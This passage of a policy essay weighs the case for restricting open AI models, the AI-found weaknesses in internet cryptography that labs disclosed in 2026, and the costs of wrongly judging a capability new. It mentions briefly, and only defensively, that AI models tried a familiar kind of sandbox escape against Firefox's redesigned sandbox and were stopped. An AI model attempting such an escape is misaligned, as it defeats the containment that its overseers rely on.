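The case for limiting open models also depends on how scarce their abilities are. Stopping the release of a new open model achieves little if the model adds little to those already in circulation, but could prevent a lot of harm if it would be the first to give criminals a certain ability, whether or not skilled people already have it. Nobody can withdraw an open model after its release the way Anthropic withdrew its closed models in June.

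In July 2026 a large group of companies signed a letter against such limits. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and later OpenAI. In his summary, one of their arguments is that closed models can also leak, fail or be misused. That is true, but a developer can still monitor and update a closed model, so the argument doesn't show that open and closed releases are equally risky.

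Limits in one country also don't bind developers in another. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes concern in Washington about Chinese open models, and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying the Chinese models' progress is "not an argument against openness". If Chinese models match the best American open ones, an American limit mainly affects who supplies the model. If they are a year behind, the limit might allow a year for patching.

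### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

The cryptography case makes the problem harder, because companies and governments are keeping most of the evidence secret. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed" and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which use different mathematics.

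A weakness in mathematics has always existed, just as a 27-year-old bug has existed for 27 years, but that doesn't show whether people could have found it. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The centre is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, so its experts may be comparing the discovery with secret as well as published research.

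Cryptographers have made important discoveries in secret. In the 1970s, IBM researchers working on a US encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack and kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA. Two academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. Anyone judging from public papers alone would have called it new then, although IBM had known about it for well over a decade.

The claim that only AI could have found a flaw is stronger in cryptography than in much ordinary software. A flaw can survive in neglected code because nobody looked, but mathematicians and spies have strong reasons to attack widely used encryption. Neglect therefore can't explain the encryption weaknesses, though people might have found them with a few more years of work. Outsiders can't assess how hard they were to find without seeing the methods, which the companies won't publish.

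The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed this at the time. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. The companies' joint statement announced no pause. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the agency is considering tighter restrictions.

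A pause makes more sense if very few others could make the same discovery, which Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, doubts. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI labs, and that a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar ones. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies but opposes slowing research itself. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the labs cite her in defence of their own research, so neither she nor the labs are neutral.

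The separate discoveries give her argument some support. If each lab had a 10% chance of finding such a weakness, both would succeed only 1% of the time. If each had a 70% chance, both would succeed 49% of the time. Two successes therefore suggest that the discoveries weren't very hard for labs with such models. But the companies didn't say they found the same weaknesses or show how close anyone without their models was to making similar discoveries. VandeHei reports that Google had also told the government about unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent.

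The best reply to Goldwasser is that nobody can steal research a lab hasn't done, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work. Temporary secrecy can also be useful. IBM's method stayed out of public papers for more than ten years, and even one year might give many organisations time to change their encryption. But a pause could leave defenders unsure which systems to replace first, and it can't protect messages that spies have already recorded to decrypt later.

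The labs chose a middle course. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule. That move is justified even if the attack could have been found without AI. Governments had recommended it for years because of quantum computers, and any credible new attack is a reason to do it sooner.

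Officials struggled to explain how urgent the encryption flaws were. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two US notices from December 2. Three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the NSA used the other to call the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true if the danger is serious but not immediate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

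### The cost of each mistake

If officials mistake an existing method at larger scale for a new ability, they may rely too much on withholding the model. This doesn't stop attackers who have skilled staff or similar tools, and defenders who obey the rules lose a cheap way to find flaws. Officials may also neglect measures that would work against every attacker, such as faster patching, because they think the model is the whole problem.

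Anyone who mistakes a new AI capability for an existing method at larger scale may rely on defences that don't work against it. Firefox's redesigned sandbox stopped AI models that tried a familiar kind of escape, but that doesn't show whether it would stop an unfamiliar kind. The mistake is worst where defences take years to replace. A company can often patch a faulty program within days, but replacing encryption across banks, phones and government systems takes much longer.

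An invented example shows how the two costs affect a decision. Suppose restricting a model needlessly costs $1 billion, mostly because flaws stay unfixed for longer, while releasing a model that gives attackers a truly new ability costs $20 billion. If p is the probability that the ability is new, restriction is the cheaper choice when

p × $20 billion > (1 − p) × $1 billion,

or when p is above about 4.8%. But suppose there is an 80% chance that attackers will soon get a similar model anyway. Restriction then prevents only $4 billion of the expected damage, and p has to be above 20%. The spread of similar models can therefore change the right decision even if the evidence about novelty stays the same.

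The example leaves out the damage from a scaled existing method, which could be enormous by itself. It also treats both choices as final. A government can lift a restriction after 18 days, but a developer can't take back open weights, so waiting for evidence is easier to justify before an open release than before a closed one. Waiting also does permanent harm if attackers use a flaw that the model would have helped someone fix.

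The burden of proof affects which mistake is more common. Under a rule like Meta's highest level, evaluators have to show that no other means would work, so they will tend to miss new abilities. OpenAI acted on Astra when it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and that standard will tend to produce false alarms. Neither tendency is wrong in itself, but a company that requires near-certainty before it restricts a model should be able to explain why missing a danger would do little harm.
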